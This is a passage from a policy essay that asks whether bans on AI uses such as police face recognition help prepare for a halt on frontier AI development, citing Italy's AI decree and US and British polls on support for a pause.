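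This is a good reason to strengthen the remedies of use bans before copying them, but a weaker reason to ignore the bans' failures. Police forces and laboratories both have an interest in interpreting exceptions broadly and keeping quiet about it, and the higher stakes in development make those habits more dangerous. Only the lesson about going first depends on something that development clearly lacks.

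The opposite view is that use bans prepare the way for a halt by creating regulators, legal precedents and public support. Italy's decree gives this view some support. It opened the way to live face recognition, but it also made it a crime to omit required safety measures when designing or training high-risk AI. According to Mondaq, the penalty is one to five years in prison if the omission endangers people's lives or safety. Lawmakers who had begun with a use of AI went on to regulate how developers make it. However, they did not limit its capabilities, and much of their agenda came from the EU's AI Act. The Garante's inspectors know how to examine a database of faces, but that does little to prepare them to check whether a cluster of chips is training a model.

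Polls suggest that a halt on development may not need use bans to build public support. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 46 percent of American adults thought that widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25 percent would oppose it. In a YouGov poll reported by *Time* in February 2025, 60 percent of respondents in Britain wanted to outlaw developing AI smarter than humans. Finke notes that there is little data from most other countries.

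The comparison is rough because Pew asked whether a technology was good, while the other two polls asked about a prohibition. All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026. People may have found it easier to support a halt because they had never lived under one. The New Orleans council likewise backed its ban by a wide margin before crime rose.
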